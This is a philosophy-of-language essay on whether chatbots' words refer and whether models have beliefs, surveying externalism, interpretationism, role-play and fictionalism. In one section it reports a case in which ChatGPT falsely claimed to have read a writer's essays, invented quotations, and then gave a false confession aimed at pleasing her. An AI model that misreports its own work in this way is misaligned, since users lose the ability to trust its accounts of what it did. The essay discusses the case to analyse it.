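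Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water". In 1975 he described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is some other compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. If nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because those are the liquids the two communities have been talking about. Putnam also considered people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech," he is wrong, because he uses "beech" for whatever the experts count as beeches.

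This is externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on causal and social links outside the speaker's head.

### From Luke to a language model

If a language model trained on the article Luke read prints the sentence he texted, a sceptic might object, much as Bender and Koller did, that the model has received only strings of letters. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that those strings have histories, because the people who wrote the training texts were using "Peano" to talk about Peano. Neither the model nor Luke has access to that history, and Luke wrongly believes that the name leads back to the person who proved incompleteness.

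If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would have no such history and so would not be about Peano. Bender and Koller's octopus, by contrast, got the word "coconut" from people who were talking about coconuts, so an externalist can hold that the word refers to coconuts even in the octopus's messages.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that, to decide whether a model's words refer, we should ask whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, not whether it has met him. They do not claim to have proved that models' words do refer. Perhaps members of a community must be able to draw some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That requirement would not exclude models, since they learn connections between words better than anything else.

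They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. Izzy learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Most people would say he had joined our speech community and was referring to Peano. This is good evidence that a speaker needs no contact with the world except through text, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and we naturally assume that he intends to say so.

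### Four ways around Kripke's condition

That assumption matters because Kripke required, in addition to the chain, that a speaker intend to use a name as their source did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention. If models have no intentions, they seem to fail this condition.

Mandelkern and Linzen, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, think an implicit intention would be enough, but they leave open whether a model could have even that.

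In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. He separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so once a speaker has learned a name, she goes on referring to its bearer unless she decides to use it differently. But when she first learns it, something has to ensure that her use will continue that of earlier speakers. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that design does it in models, because developers build them to use words just as they are used in the training texts.

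The philosopher Mitchell Green replied to Koch in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (*Philosophy of AI*). He doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as people. Models learn words by building numerical representations from statistics, and a model that sees nothing cannot describe a beach ball in front of it as red. This does not seem to refute Koch's view. A woman blind since birth can't do that either, but her word "red" still refers to red. Koch needs only a mechanism that preserves reference, and it could be quite unlike ours.

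Green also gives a harder example, the name "Aristotle", which the training texts use for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A model designed to continue past usage will use the name for both men, so its design cannot determine which one it has named on a given occasion. Green thinks the rest of the text will often settle this, as when the sentence is about the doctrine of the four causes, but that sometimes nothing will. He doesn't think such ambiguity counts against the view that models' words have meaning, since people are also sometimes ambiguous without noticing.

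Jessica Pepp answers that reference requires no intention at all. The aardvark example can support this view. Kripke needed to explain why the animal's name doesn't refer to the emperor, and we can say that its owner started a new chain with a new baptism. Someone who doesn't start a new chain continues the old one, whatever she does or doesn't intend. This is simpler than Koch's answer. However, the owner's decision seems to make this a new baptism, so intentions might still be needed to introduce a name even if they aren't needed to pass it on.

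In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that we should judge models by theories of how words get their meaning, not by theories of how mental states do. He applies two such theories. One comes from Gareth Evans, who thought Kripke had given intentions the wrong role. Evans's example is "Madagascar", which originally named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood the name and applied it to the island, although he presumably meant to use it as his informants did. It now refers to the island, so intending to preserve a name's reference does not guarantee that the reference stays the same.

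Evans proposed that each name belongs to a practice in which a community shares information about the name's bearer. Producers can add to this information because they deal with the bearer directly, while consumers only take it up. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", but we still refer to him when we use it. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have clearly taken up a lot of the shared information, since they can answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase their answers. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

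Grindrod's other theory comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains the meaning of words by why people keep reproducing them. Speakers keep saying "It's raining", and hearers keep responding, because both benefit when hearers correctly come to believe that it is raining. A particular use gets its meaning from this history even if it fails to produce any belief, much as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. On Millikan's theory, the ants' marks mean nothing because the function of the words played no part in producing them. Grindrod thinks the function does play a part when a model produces a word, since the model has picked up on the factors that led people to use that word. He denies that it does when a program merely prints whichever word most often follows the last one. But such a program also repeats words because people found them useful, and it is hard to say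 how much analysis of past usage is enough.

Emma Borg appeals to deference to the community. According to Grindrod, she argued in 2008 that Grice might be right about how conventions begin but wrong about what it takes to follow them. Somebody may once have had to intend a sound to mean *beech*, but later speakers can rely on the resulting convention. A model could likewise defer to us, as Putnam's speaker defers to experts on trees. This may not avoid the problem. If deferring means *intending* to use words as others do, it is the intention that Kripke required. If it only means being disposed to follow other people's usage and accept correction, chatbots largely do defer, but the position is then close to Koch's.

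All four answers depend on history to connect a model's words to the world, which seems right for names people already use. None fully explains why a string of letters counts as one word rather than another with the same spelling.

### Which word did the speaker produce?

Stone and Stojnić try to explain this by starting with human beings. A word is more than a shape or a sound, since people can misspell a word and still have written it, while a wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" in the sand has not written anything. "Racket" is two different words because the two have different histories. The one for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

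On the usual view, a speaker's intention determines which of these words she has produced. Stone and Stojnić reject this because of what psychologists have learned about how people speak:

1. The speaker has something in mind that she wants to express, for example that her tennis racket is broken.
2. The concept of a racket activates the word "racket" in her mental lexicon, her store of words. It also activates related words, such as "bat" and "ball".
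3. The most active word wins. This is called lexical selection.
4. Further processes give the word its grammatical form and its sounds, and she says it.

Each step can go wrong. If lexical selection yields "bat" instead of "racket", she will say "tennis bat". If sounds change places at a later step, she may say "fig beet" instead of "big feet". In the first case she has produced the word "bat", although she intended "racket". Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word she produces depends on lexical selection, not on her intention. They add that an item in her lexicon is the word "bat" because a causal chain connects it, through other speakers, to the occasion when somebody coined it.

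Once a speaker has produced a word, it has its ordinary meaning. Suppose someone in a quiz means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats". Her answer is false because "rats" still means rats, and she loses the point even if everyone can tell it was a slip.

Slips are a serious problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They hold that even a general intention to speak like everyone else would not settle which kind of bat someone meant, so it would not be enough for them to say that the contestant still had a general intention to speak English. If a slip produces the word "bat", and the speaker had no specific intention to use it, something else must determine which "bat" it is, and lexical selection could do this. It can also explain why Sita, who mistook a cricket bat for an animal, said something false about an animal. She was thinking of an animal, which activated the word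 for the animal.

Stone and Stojnić also tell two stories about a doctor. Dr. X wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to have her medication at six o'clock. His watch shows four, so he points at the room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, and can fairly say he did what he was told, although the doctor intended a different patient and a different time. In the other story, Dr. X writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and sends it to the nurse by mistake. The nurse tests a patient at four. He misunderstands what the doctor meant, but the message did have a meaning.

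These stories show that an instruction can differ from anything its author intended, but not that it could exist without any intention, since Dr. X did intend to give an instruction in English. Sleep talking is a better test of that. When the engineer murmurs "The bridge is safe" in her sleep, she isn't claiming anything, but her husband can still wonder whether it is true. That suggests the words have kept their meaning, as Stone and Stojnić would predict, because her mental lexicon was still active even though she wasn't acting intentionally.

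The meaning of "she" does not determine who she is, but Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language also determine whom a pronoun refers to. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to find this sentence wrong, as if the writer had called Reagan "her". They could easily guess that "her" was meant to be Thatcher, which would make good sense, but the sentence would still sound wrong. Stone and Stojnić infer that when we compare two attitudes in this way, a rule of English connects the pronoun to the person in the matching position, here Reagan.

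On their own account, some sentences have more than one structure. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," Liz poked Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts, but she poked Phil if it describes her response to the tickling. The structure determines who "him" refers to, but we still need to know which structure the speaker produced, so the theory has replaced a question about reference with one about structure. For a human speaker, the process that produced the sentence might answer that question. Whether it also does for a chatbot depends on how similar the chatbot's process is to the human one.

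### Does a language model select words?

Stone and Stojnić think the processes are similar enough. At the start of training, a model's contextual embeddings of "racket", the activations that represent the word in a particular text, differ only randomly. Training then pushes some of them in a direction that helps the model predict nearby words like "tennis" and "serve", and others in a direction that helps it predict "din" and "banging". By the end, the model distinguishes the two words. A child who knows only the tennis word does much the same when she hears her father shout "Cut the racket!" She could conclude that he wants her to saw a tennis racket in half, but she would do better to conclude that there is a second word "racket".

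Models do sort the senses of ambiguous words, but most of the evidence concerns how they read text. The two studies of word senses that Stone and Stojnić cite examined BERT, a 2018 model that fills gaps in finished text and does not write replies. When a chatbot writes "bat", the token enters the network only after sampling has picked it, so some of the sorting may happen after the word has been chosen. A human speaker selects one of two lexical items spelled "bat", whereas a model's vocabulary contains a single token for both.

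This matters little in most conversations. If a user asks about flying mammals, the token "bat" becomes probable because of what the model learned from texts about animals. That links the token causally to the animal word and not to the other one, which is all Stone and Stojnić's theory requires. The analogy fails when nothing in the conversation favours either word. Suppose someone asks a model for a random English sentence, and it prints "A bat is stuck in the window." If Sita says this, she has selected one of the two words, even if we can't tell which. But the model may have become likely to print "bat" because of both words, in which case there might be no fact about which one it printed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then be right about this sentence, but only because the conversation provides so little context.

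Stone and Stojnić accept that their standard is low. They say a mindless program that stitched together and paraphrased passages from a library would also produce meaningful English. They compare chatbots to chess programs, which make real moves because their designers built them to conform to the rules of chess, even though the programs aren't trying to follow those rules.

### Uttering words as words

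Green reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinctions between several things a person does when she says something. She performs a *phatic* act if she utters words as words of a certain language, with a certain grammar. If she also understands what they mean, Green counts this as a *locutionary* act. An *illocutionary* act, such as claiming or promising, also commits her to something.

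Green imagines uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means. He knows that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and he could replace the verb with another. That is enough for a phatic act. We can report the act by quoting him, and the quoted words keep their Swahili meaning, that the dog barks. If a dog is barking, he has said something true without knowing what it was. But dust that settles on a kitchen counter in the shape of the same letters does not form words, because grammar played no part in how it fell.

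There is good evidence that language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their ordinary meaning. He thinks Bender and her colleagues were wrong to infer from a lack of communicative intent that the text has no meaning. Koch's argument covers only names and words for kinds of things, but Green's also covers words like "and" and "every", which no one ever attached to an object in a baptism.

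The argument depends on what a phatic act requires. Austin said that a monkey's noise that sounds exactly like "go" is not a phatic act, because the speaker has to utter the words *as* belonging to a vocabulary. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that only someone with an implicit intention to speak the language can do that. Green replaces this intention with sensitivity to grammar, which is easier for a machine to have. But this sensitivity doesn't determine which language the words belong to, because another possible language could have the same grammar and different meanings. Green's sentence belongs to Swahili because he got it from Swahili speakers. So his argument also needs the history of the words, and it works best as a supplement to externalism.

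### Names that nobody has used before

The past use of words can't explain everything a model produces. Lederman and Mahowald, who compared models with photocopiers, use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that a language model is a technology that, like a library or a printing press, passes on meaning people created without creating any of its own. The view can account for many new sentences because they are made of old words. New names are the hardest cases for it, since no earlier speaker used them for the same thing.

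As Stone and Stojnić report, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to give a historical figure a new name and describe the person. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, played a critical role in the Revolution, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But no chain of speakers connects "Marion Starlight" to him, so the model cannot have passed on a reference that the name already had.

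Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if the name refers to Robespierre, GPT-4 must have intended it to. They can make sense of this with interpretationism, on which a system has an intention if ascribing it best explains the system's behaviour. This solution abandons pure bibliotechnism, since a library doesn't intend anything. Externalism was attractive here because it let us explain how a chatbot's words refer without deciding whether it has a mind, and the solution gives that up too.

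Another solution is that the old words give the new name its reference. Kripke allowed that a description can introduce a name, as when the London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. Koch points out that a model can't name something by pointing at it, but could introduce a name by a description, and users could then take up the name. Perhaps "Marion Starlight" refers to whoever fits the description in GPT-4's text. But most of that description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. And the London police *decided* to use their name for the murderer. If the model decides nothing, we need to know why its description introduces a name instead of making claims, true or false, about somebody the name already stands for.

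Stone and Stojnić answer that the reference of a new name depends on the circumstances in which someone introduces it and on rules of discourse, never on an intention. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and writes a similar text about Marion Starlight, hoping to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary. But she misremembers her history, and everything she writes is true of Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić think the text is nevertheless about Robespierre.

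This is doubtful. Suppose we guess Robespierre, and the friend says, "No, it was Barras. Wasn't he executed?" We would naturally reply that she had got her facts wrong *about Barras*, and it would be odd to insist that she had been right about Robespierre all along. The case resembles Luke's, in which a name refers to one man although the speaker's beliefs fit another. If her choice of Barras determines what the name refers to, then intentions can matter when someone introduces a name, and we still don't know what determines the reference for GPT-4.

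The theory does better with drawings. Lederman and Mahowald also asked a model to name elements of a picture it had produced. Suppose the picture shows a rooster and a frog, and the model prints "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker." Nobody had mentioned this rooster before, because it did not exist until the model drew it. But "the rooster" is an ordinary English phrase, and the picture contains only one rooster. A friend who mixed up the two names and wrote this sentence would have named the rooster Ted, whatever she had intended. If a person can name the rooster Ted without intending to, a model might be able to as well.

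If the user then types "Make Ted bigger," she intends to talk about the cockerel, and nobody disputes that a human user can have such an intention. Grindrod mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that what happens after an utterance can help determine what it referred to. If that is right, the user's reply could help determine that the model's first use of "Ted" already referred to the cockerel. Otherwise, the name began to refer only when she used it.

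The drawing raises a difficulty for Grindrod's claim that models are only ever consumers of names. A producer can add information about a name's bearer because she deals with the bearer directly. The model made the cockerel and can give the user new information about it, such as that its tail has seven feathers, so it seems to be a producer in this small practice. Grindrod could reply that the model has information about the cockerel only through the code or text it wrote, but the cockerel exists only as that code or text.

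New names therefore limit the view that words keep their meaning whatever produces them, but do not refute it, since almost everything a chatbot prints consists of old words. Old words can give a new name its reference when a description and a picture leave only one candidate. If several candidates remain, as with Marion Starlight, it is unclear whether anything short of an intention could determine which one the name refers to.

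### False sentences without a speaker

Defenders of the view limit their claims. Koch argues that models' words refer, without claiming that the models themselves refer to things by using them. Green takes no position on whether models understand what they say or can make assertions.

A conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025 shows why the distinction matters. She gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It praised them lavishly. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word," and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić say that ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, and they count its answer as false.

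The answer contains the word "I", which normally refers to whoever is speaking. If nobody is speaking, "I" could refer to the network, the Assistant character or the whole system that the company runs. We don't need to decide which here, because none of them had read the essays, so the sentence is false in each case.

Guinzburg could show that ChatGPT's answer was false by pointing out that the quoted lines weren't in her essay, but this doesn't settle whether ChatGPT lied. A liar has to say something she believes to be false, and she usually intends to deceive somebody. Guinzburg couldn't tell from her essay whether anyone had meant to deceive her.

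## The view that language models have beliefs and intentions of their own

ChatGPT lied to Guinzburg only if it believed that it hadn't read her essays and meant to tell her that it had. Some philosophers think that chatbots have beliefs and intentions, or at least that we have good evidence that they do. One argument for this view relies on interpretationism, which ascribes beliefs and intentions to a system wherever they best explain its behaviour.

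### What an interpreter ascribes

Dennett, who denied that even human thoughts have original intentionality, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. With enough knowledge of physics, one could work out where every electric current in a chess computer will flow. Someone who knows the program could work out which move it will select. A human opponent usually assumes instead that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expects it to make the best move it can find.

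Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. An interpreter ascribes the beliefs and goals that a system ought to have in its situation, and then predicts that it will act rationally on them. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. The ascription must also let us predict something we couldn't predict already. Saying that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the room and believes it can do so by standing still adds nothing, because we already knew that it would stay there.

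Davidson began with a harder task, interpreting someone whose language we don't know. We can't tell what her words mean without knowing what she believes, or the reverse. Davidson's solution was to prefer interpretations that make a speaker mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings, a rule known as the principle of charity. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". If he has a clear view and knows about boats, he probably uses the word differently from us. If the boat is far away, he has probably misjudged the position of its rear mast. We choose whichever explanation best fits the other things he says and does.

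An ascription is false, on this approach, if another makes better sense of the whole pattern. We can try this with Guinzburg's conversation. After she had caught ChatGPT out, it promised her "a full, honest response" and explained that it could usually read articles on the website Medium but had failed to open one on Substack. As Stone and Stojnić point out, it hadn't read the Medium articles either. There are at least three ways to interpret this:

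- ChatGPT believed it had read the essays. It would then have been sincere, but it is hard to explain why it quoted lines that weren't there and later gave up the claim so easily.
- It knew it hadn't read them and lied. This explains the first assurance, but not why the confession was false too.
- It produced whatever seemed to suit her at each point, first praise, then reassurance and finally an apology. This fits the whole conversation without ascribing any belief about whether it had read the essays.

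The third interpretation seems best, so an interpretationist should hesitate to call ChatGPT a liar here. She might still ascribe to it an aim to please. She also has good reason to ascribe to it a belief about Madrid if it names Madrid whenever someone asks for Spain's capital, corrects users who suggest Barcelona, and sends travellers to Madrid when they want to visit the Spanish parliament.

Davidson argued in "Turing's Test" (1990) that typed answers alone can't show that a computer means anything, because an interpreter also has to see how its words are connected to objects and events.

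### The Whole Hog argument

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest version of the view with a short argument:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it.
3. Answering a question is a speech act, and so an action. Whatever acts has intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.
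4. ChatGPT therefore has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever's view differs slightly from interpretationism, which holds that having a mind consists in behaving in a certain way. They claim only that such behaviour is strong evidence of a mind. They compare it to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to doubt that he did it.

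Cappelen and Dever think we can establish the first step by talking to ChatGPT. A biologist can find a frog without a theory of what makes something a frog, and we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, without first settling what a language is. They add that people are excellent at detecting minds. We don't mistake refrigerators for thinkers or our neighbours for furniture, and they would put our success rate at well over 99%.

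That record is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the cases are easy. A birdwatcher who has never misidentified a duck may still be fooled by a good decoy. Developers train chatbots on human writing and reward replies that people like, so we should expect the output to contain many of the signs we use to recognise minds, whether or not chatbots have them. Cappelen and Dever accept that we could be wrong about chatbots but think that nobody has given us a reason to take that possibility seriously. The training seems to be such a reason, because it makes our first impressions weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that chatbots lack minds.

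The second and third steps depend on what "answer" means. When we say that the refrigerator is angry, we soon take it back if someone asks whether refrigerators can really be angry. Cappelen and Dever observe that people don't take back the claim that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London, and infer that we mean such claims literally. But someone who says that a cash machine told her how much money she had will also stand by her claim if asked whether it really did. She means it literally, and she doesn't think the machine intended anything. "Tell" and "answer" seem to have an undemanding sense that applies to machines without minds. In that sense, the first step is clearly true, but it doesn't follow that the model has intentions. The inference to intentions is reasonable if "answer" is meant in a more demanding sense, but then we can't simply observe that the first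 step is true.

Cappelen and Dever consider an opponent, Adam, who accepts that Claude answers his question about Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They object that we constantly infer knowledge from correct answers, as teachers do with exams, and that Adam's view makes Claude's success look like a fluke. But a pocket calculator's correct answers are not a fluke either, and we can explain them without saying that the calculator knows arithmetic. Adam still has to explain how Claude gets so many different questions right. If the best explanation is that Claude stores information, combines it and uses it for many purposes, it may be hard to say what Claude lacks that knowledge requires.

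Stone and Stojnić object instead that, even if ChatGPT has communicative intentions, Cappelen and Dever never explain what these would be or where Grice's account of them goes wrong. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we don't need a theory of intentions before we look for them. That is a fair reply to someone who refuses to look, but an intention is always an intention to do something in particular, and we need to know what ChatGPT intends before we can say what it means. The same sentence could fit an intention to make the user believe that Madrid is the capital or an intention to give an answer the user will like. To choose between them, we would have to see what the chatbot does when only one of them is fulfilled, for example when a user is pleased with an answer that she has misunderstood.

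Another reply is that Grice's standard is too demanding even for people. A two-year-old who points and says "Doggy!" means that there is a dog. To meet Grice's standard, she would have to intend her father to believe this because he recognises that she intends him to. She can hardly have that intention, since children of that age have at best a limited grasp of what other people believe. If she can mean something without it, we shouldn't require it of Claude.

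This is a good reason to lower the standard, but Claude would still have to meet the lower one. The child wants her father to notice the dog. If he looks the wrong way, she points again or tugs at his sleeve, and she stops once he has seen it. Stone and Stojnić doubt that what chatbots do depends in this way on whether they have got something across. But if a user replies that she has booked her flight to Barcelona to see the capital, a chatbot will often correct her. It can't check whether a user who says nothing has understood, but somebody who writes a letter can't check this about a silent reader either.

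### Is the behaviour stable enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They cite experiments on models' activations to argue that language models have such representations, but find the evidence for the dispositions inconclusive.

Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the doubt that a system that only produces text can act. They argue that a person who could only send messages would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) in which chatbots played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if it had previously received them. The GPT-4 version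 didn't, but it tended to ask for less as the receiver if it had previously made offers. Goldstein and Levinstein think such behaviour suggests an ability to plan around other players.

They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. Slight changes in the wording of a request can greatly change what a chatbot does, which makes it hard to see its replies as different means to the same end. Cappelen and Dever describe someone asking ChatGPT 3.5 for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that Dave Yeates had walked across in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. Asked immediately afterwards whether one can cross the Channel on foot, it replied that one can't, because the sea is too wide and too deep.

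Cappelen and Dever reply that people are inconsistent too. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. This shows that mistakes alone don't rule out a mind, but the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A child who claims to have walked across the Channel will usually defend her story or giggle when someone mentions the water. These reactions are signs of what she really believes, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 gave no sign that it had contradicted itself.

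Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two other replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote. This explains differences between conversations, but the two answers about the Channel came one after the other in the same conversation. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the changing answers, and the chatbot doesn't always believe what it tells us. That would fit Guinzburg's conversation, but it would also make a chatbot's sentences poor evidence of its beliefs, and so undermine the easiest way of interpreting it.

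These examples come from early chatbots, and systems that carry out long tasks give an interpreter much more evidence. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which store their plans and information as ordinary sentences and use them to decide what to do next. According to a theory associated with the philosopher David Lewis, a belief is whatever state plays the part that beliefs play in our everyday explanations of behaviour. Developers design the stored sentences to play this part, so the theory seems to imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires.

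### Who would the speaker be?

If something meant the claim that it had read Guinzburg's essays, we need to know what that thing was. The trained network is a natural candidate, but if it means everything it produces, it constantly contradicts itself. The same network may write an essay for one user arguing that the earth is flat while telling another that it is round. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because companies run many copies of a network on many machines, and two replies in one conversation may come from different ones. Guinzburg would then have received the assurance from one speaker and the apology from another, without being able to notice the change.

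In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, which serves as its memory. On this account, the same entity reassured Guinzburg and apologised to her. If she had opened a new conversation to demand another apology, she would have been addressing a different entity, one that had never told her anything.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers's account is mostly about the mechanics of chatbots and leaves out how things appear in experience. This omission may matter in explaining what users feel they are talking to. But we have to know which sentences belong to the same speaker to decide whether that speaker contradicted itself or broke a promise, and the mechanics help with that.

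A thread also differs from a persona. The Assistant appears in millions of threads, and a single thread can contain several characters, as when a user asks Claude to debate itself as two different characters. If the Assistant is the speaker, it could mean the same thing by "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in every thread. But it would be odd to say that it promised one user something because it made that promise to another user in a different thread.

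Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these entities. A system quasi-believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it, whether or not it really does. In these terms, the thread may have quasi-meant what it told Guinzburg. An interpretationist would add that, if the interpretation is good enough, there is no difference between quasi-meaning something and meaning it.

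### Role-play and make-believe

Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a part. They illustrate this with Twenty Questions, in which a user tries to guess an object that the chatbot has supposedly thought of:

1. The user asks whether it is alive, whether it is bigger than a car and so on, and the chatbot's answers are consistent.
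2. She gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers.
3. She has the software generate that last reply again. This time, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

A person playing the game would have chosen an object at the start, but Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot need not have chosen one. They describe it as maintaining many possible characters, each with its own object in mind, while the conversation gradually rules some of them out. The second answer is also a problem for Chalmers's threads, because both replies continue the same conversation and nothing in it determined which object the speaker had been thinking of. A chatbot that first wrote "piano" in its reasoning and kept that note would be more like the human player.

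On the role-play account, ChatGPT was playing a character who had read Guinzburg's essays, or perhaps one who was pretending to have read them. Either character could mean what it said, as a character in a play does, but the network would not have meant anything.

Cappelen and Dever object that playing a part takes a richer mind than answering a question. An actor who plays a geographer has to know what a geographer would say and intend to say it convincingly. If we have to ascribe mental states to Claude anyway, they would rather ascribe the ones it appears to have. This is a good objection if role-play means acting, but a network might produce a character's words without any plan to act the part, just as a flight simulator can show a plane landing in fog without intending to deceive anyone. We would then still have to decide whether a simulated character can have beliefs or only appears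 to have them.

Fictionalists think that users are the ones who pretend. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) tries to solve what he calls the Problem of Bot Speech. Chatbots give people health information and write newspaper columns, yet nearly every major theory of what gives words their meaning implies that their output is literally meaningless. His solution draws on make-believe. When children hold a tea party with leaves for cups and the wind blows a leaf away, one of the guests has lost his cup in the game, although nobody decided this. Similarly, when "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appears on the screen, it becomes part of the game that the chatbot has told us so.

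This resembles the pretence that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say readers use to supply ersatz meaning. On Mallory's account, Guinzburg could correctly say within the game that ChatGPT had lied to her, just as we can say that Iago lied to Othello, although outside the game nobody told her anything. Mallory also connects chatbots with scientific instruments, which suggests how a game could teach us facts. We could pretend that a barometer is warning us about a storm, and still learn that one is coming if the needle reliably falls before storms.

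Cappelen and Dever doubt that chatbot users are pretending. Children can stop their game or decide that the broom is now a dragon instead of a horse. Chatbot users never seem to stop, and they don't feel free to decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" was a question about films. A fictionalist can answer that readers of a novel aren't free to change what the detective says either. But those readers readily admit that there was no detective, whereas many users insist that the chatbot really did answer them. Fictionalism may therefore be better as advice about how to treat chatbots than as a description of what users already do.

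### A machine that looks up its answers

Interpretationists have to explain why behaviour should be enough for a mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time the user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person for that hour. Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, since all the intelligence in its answers would be its programmers'.

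Nobody could build this machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible hundred-word conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Cappelen and Dever can therefore dismiss it, because they treat behaviour only as evidence, and evidence can be good even if it could in principle mislead us. A language model can't be such a machine either, because its weights could store only a tiny fraction of the conversations it can have.

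But an interpretationist who says that having beliefs *consists* in behaving in the right way can't dismiss the machine so easily, because a counterexample to her view need only be possible. She could say that the machine has beliefs, which is hard to accept, or add that the behaviour must not come from a mere list. The second answer is more plausible, but then she can't decide whether Claude has beliefs without knowing something about how it produces its replies.

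### Projection and consciousness

People may also see minds in chatbots because they see minds almost everywhere. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what users typed and asking simple follow-up questions. Stone and Stojnić recount his report that users who played along felt they were talking to a sympathetic person. The tendency to credit such programs with much more than they do is now called the ELIZA effect. Cappelen and Dever reply that people weren't fooled for long. They mention a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA but objected after four of its sentences that the conversation was ridiculous.

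DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism systematically ascribes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Interpretationists can answer that they require more than an impression. If ELIZA asks about your mother, you may feel that it cares about her. But if it cared, it should remember what you told it and draw some conclusion from it, and ELIZA would soon fail that test. Projecting human traits onto a system explains why we ascribe a belief to it, but not why the ascription keeps yielding correct predictions. This answer works only if we make predictions that could fail, which a user doesn't do if they take every apology as remorse and every mistake as a lapse of memory.

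Someone might accept all the predictions and still object that only a conscious being can believe or intend anything. Searle held that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least the kind of state that could become conscious. A minute ago you probably weren't thinking about Madrid being in Europe, but you believed it and could have brought it to mind. If there is nothing it is like to be Claude, no state of Claude's could become conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly holds that believing something is partly a disposition to have certain experiences, such as surprise on learning that one was wrong.

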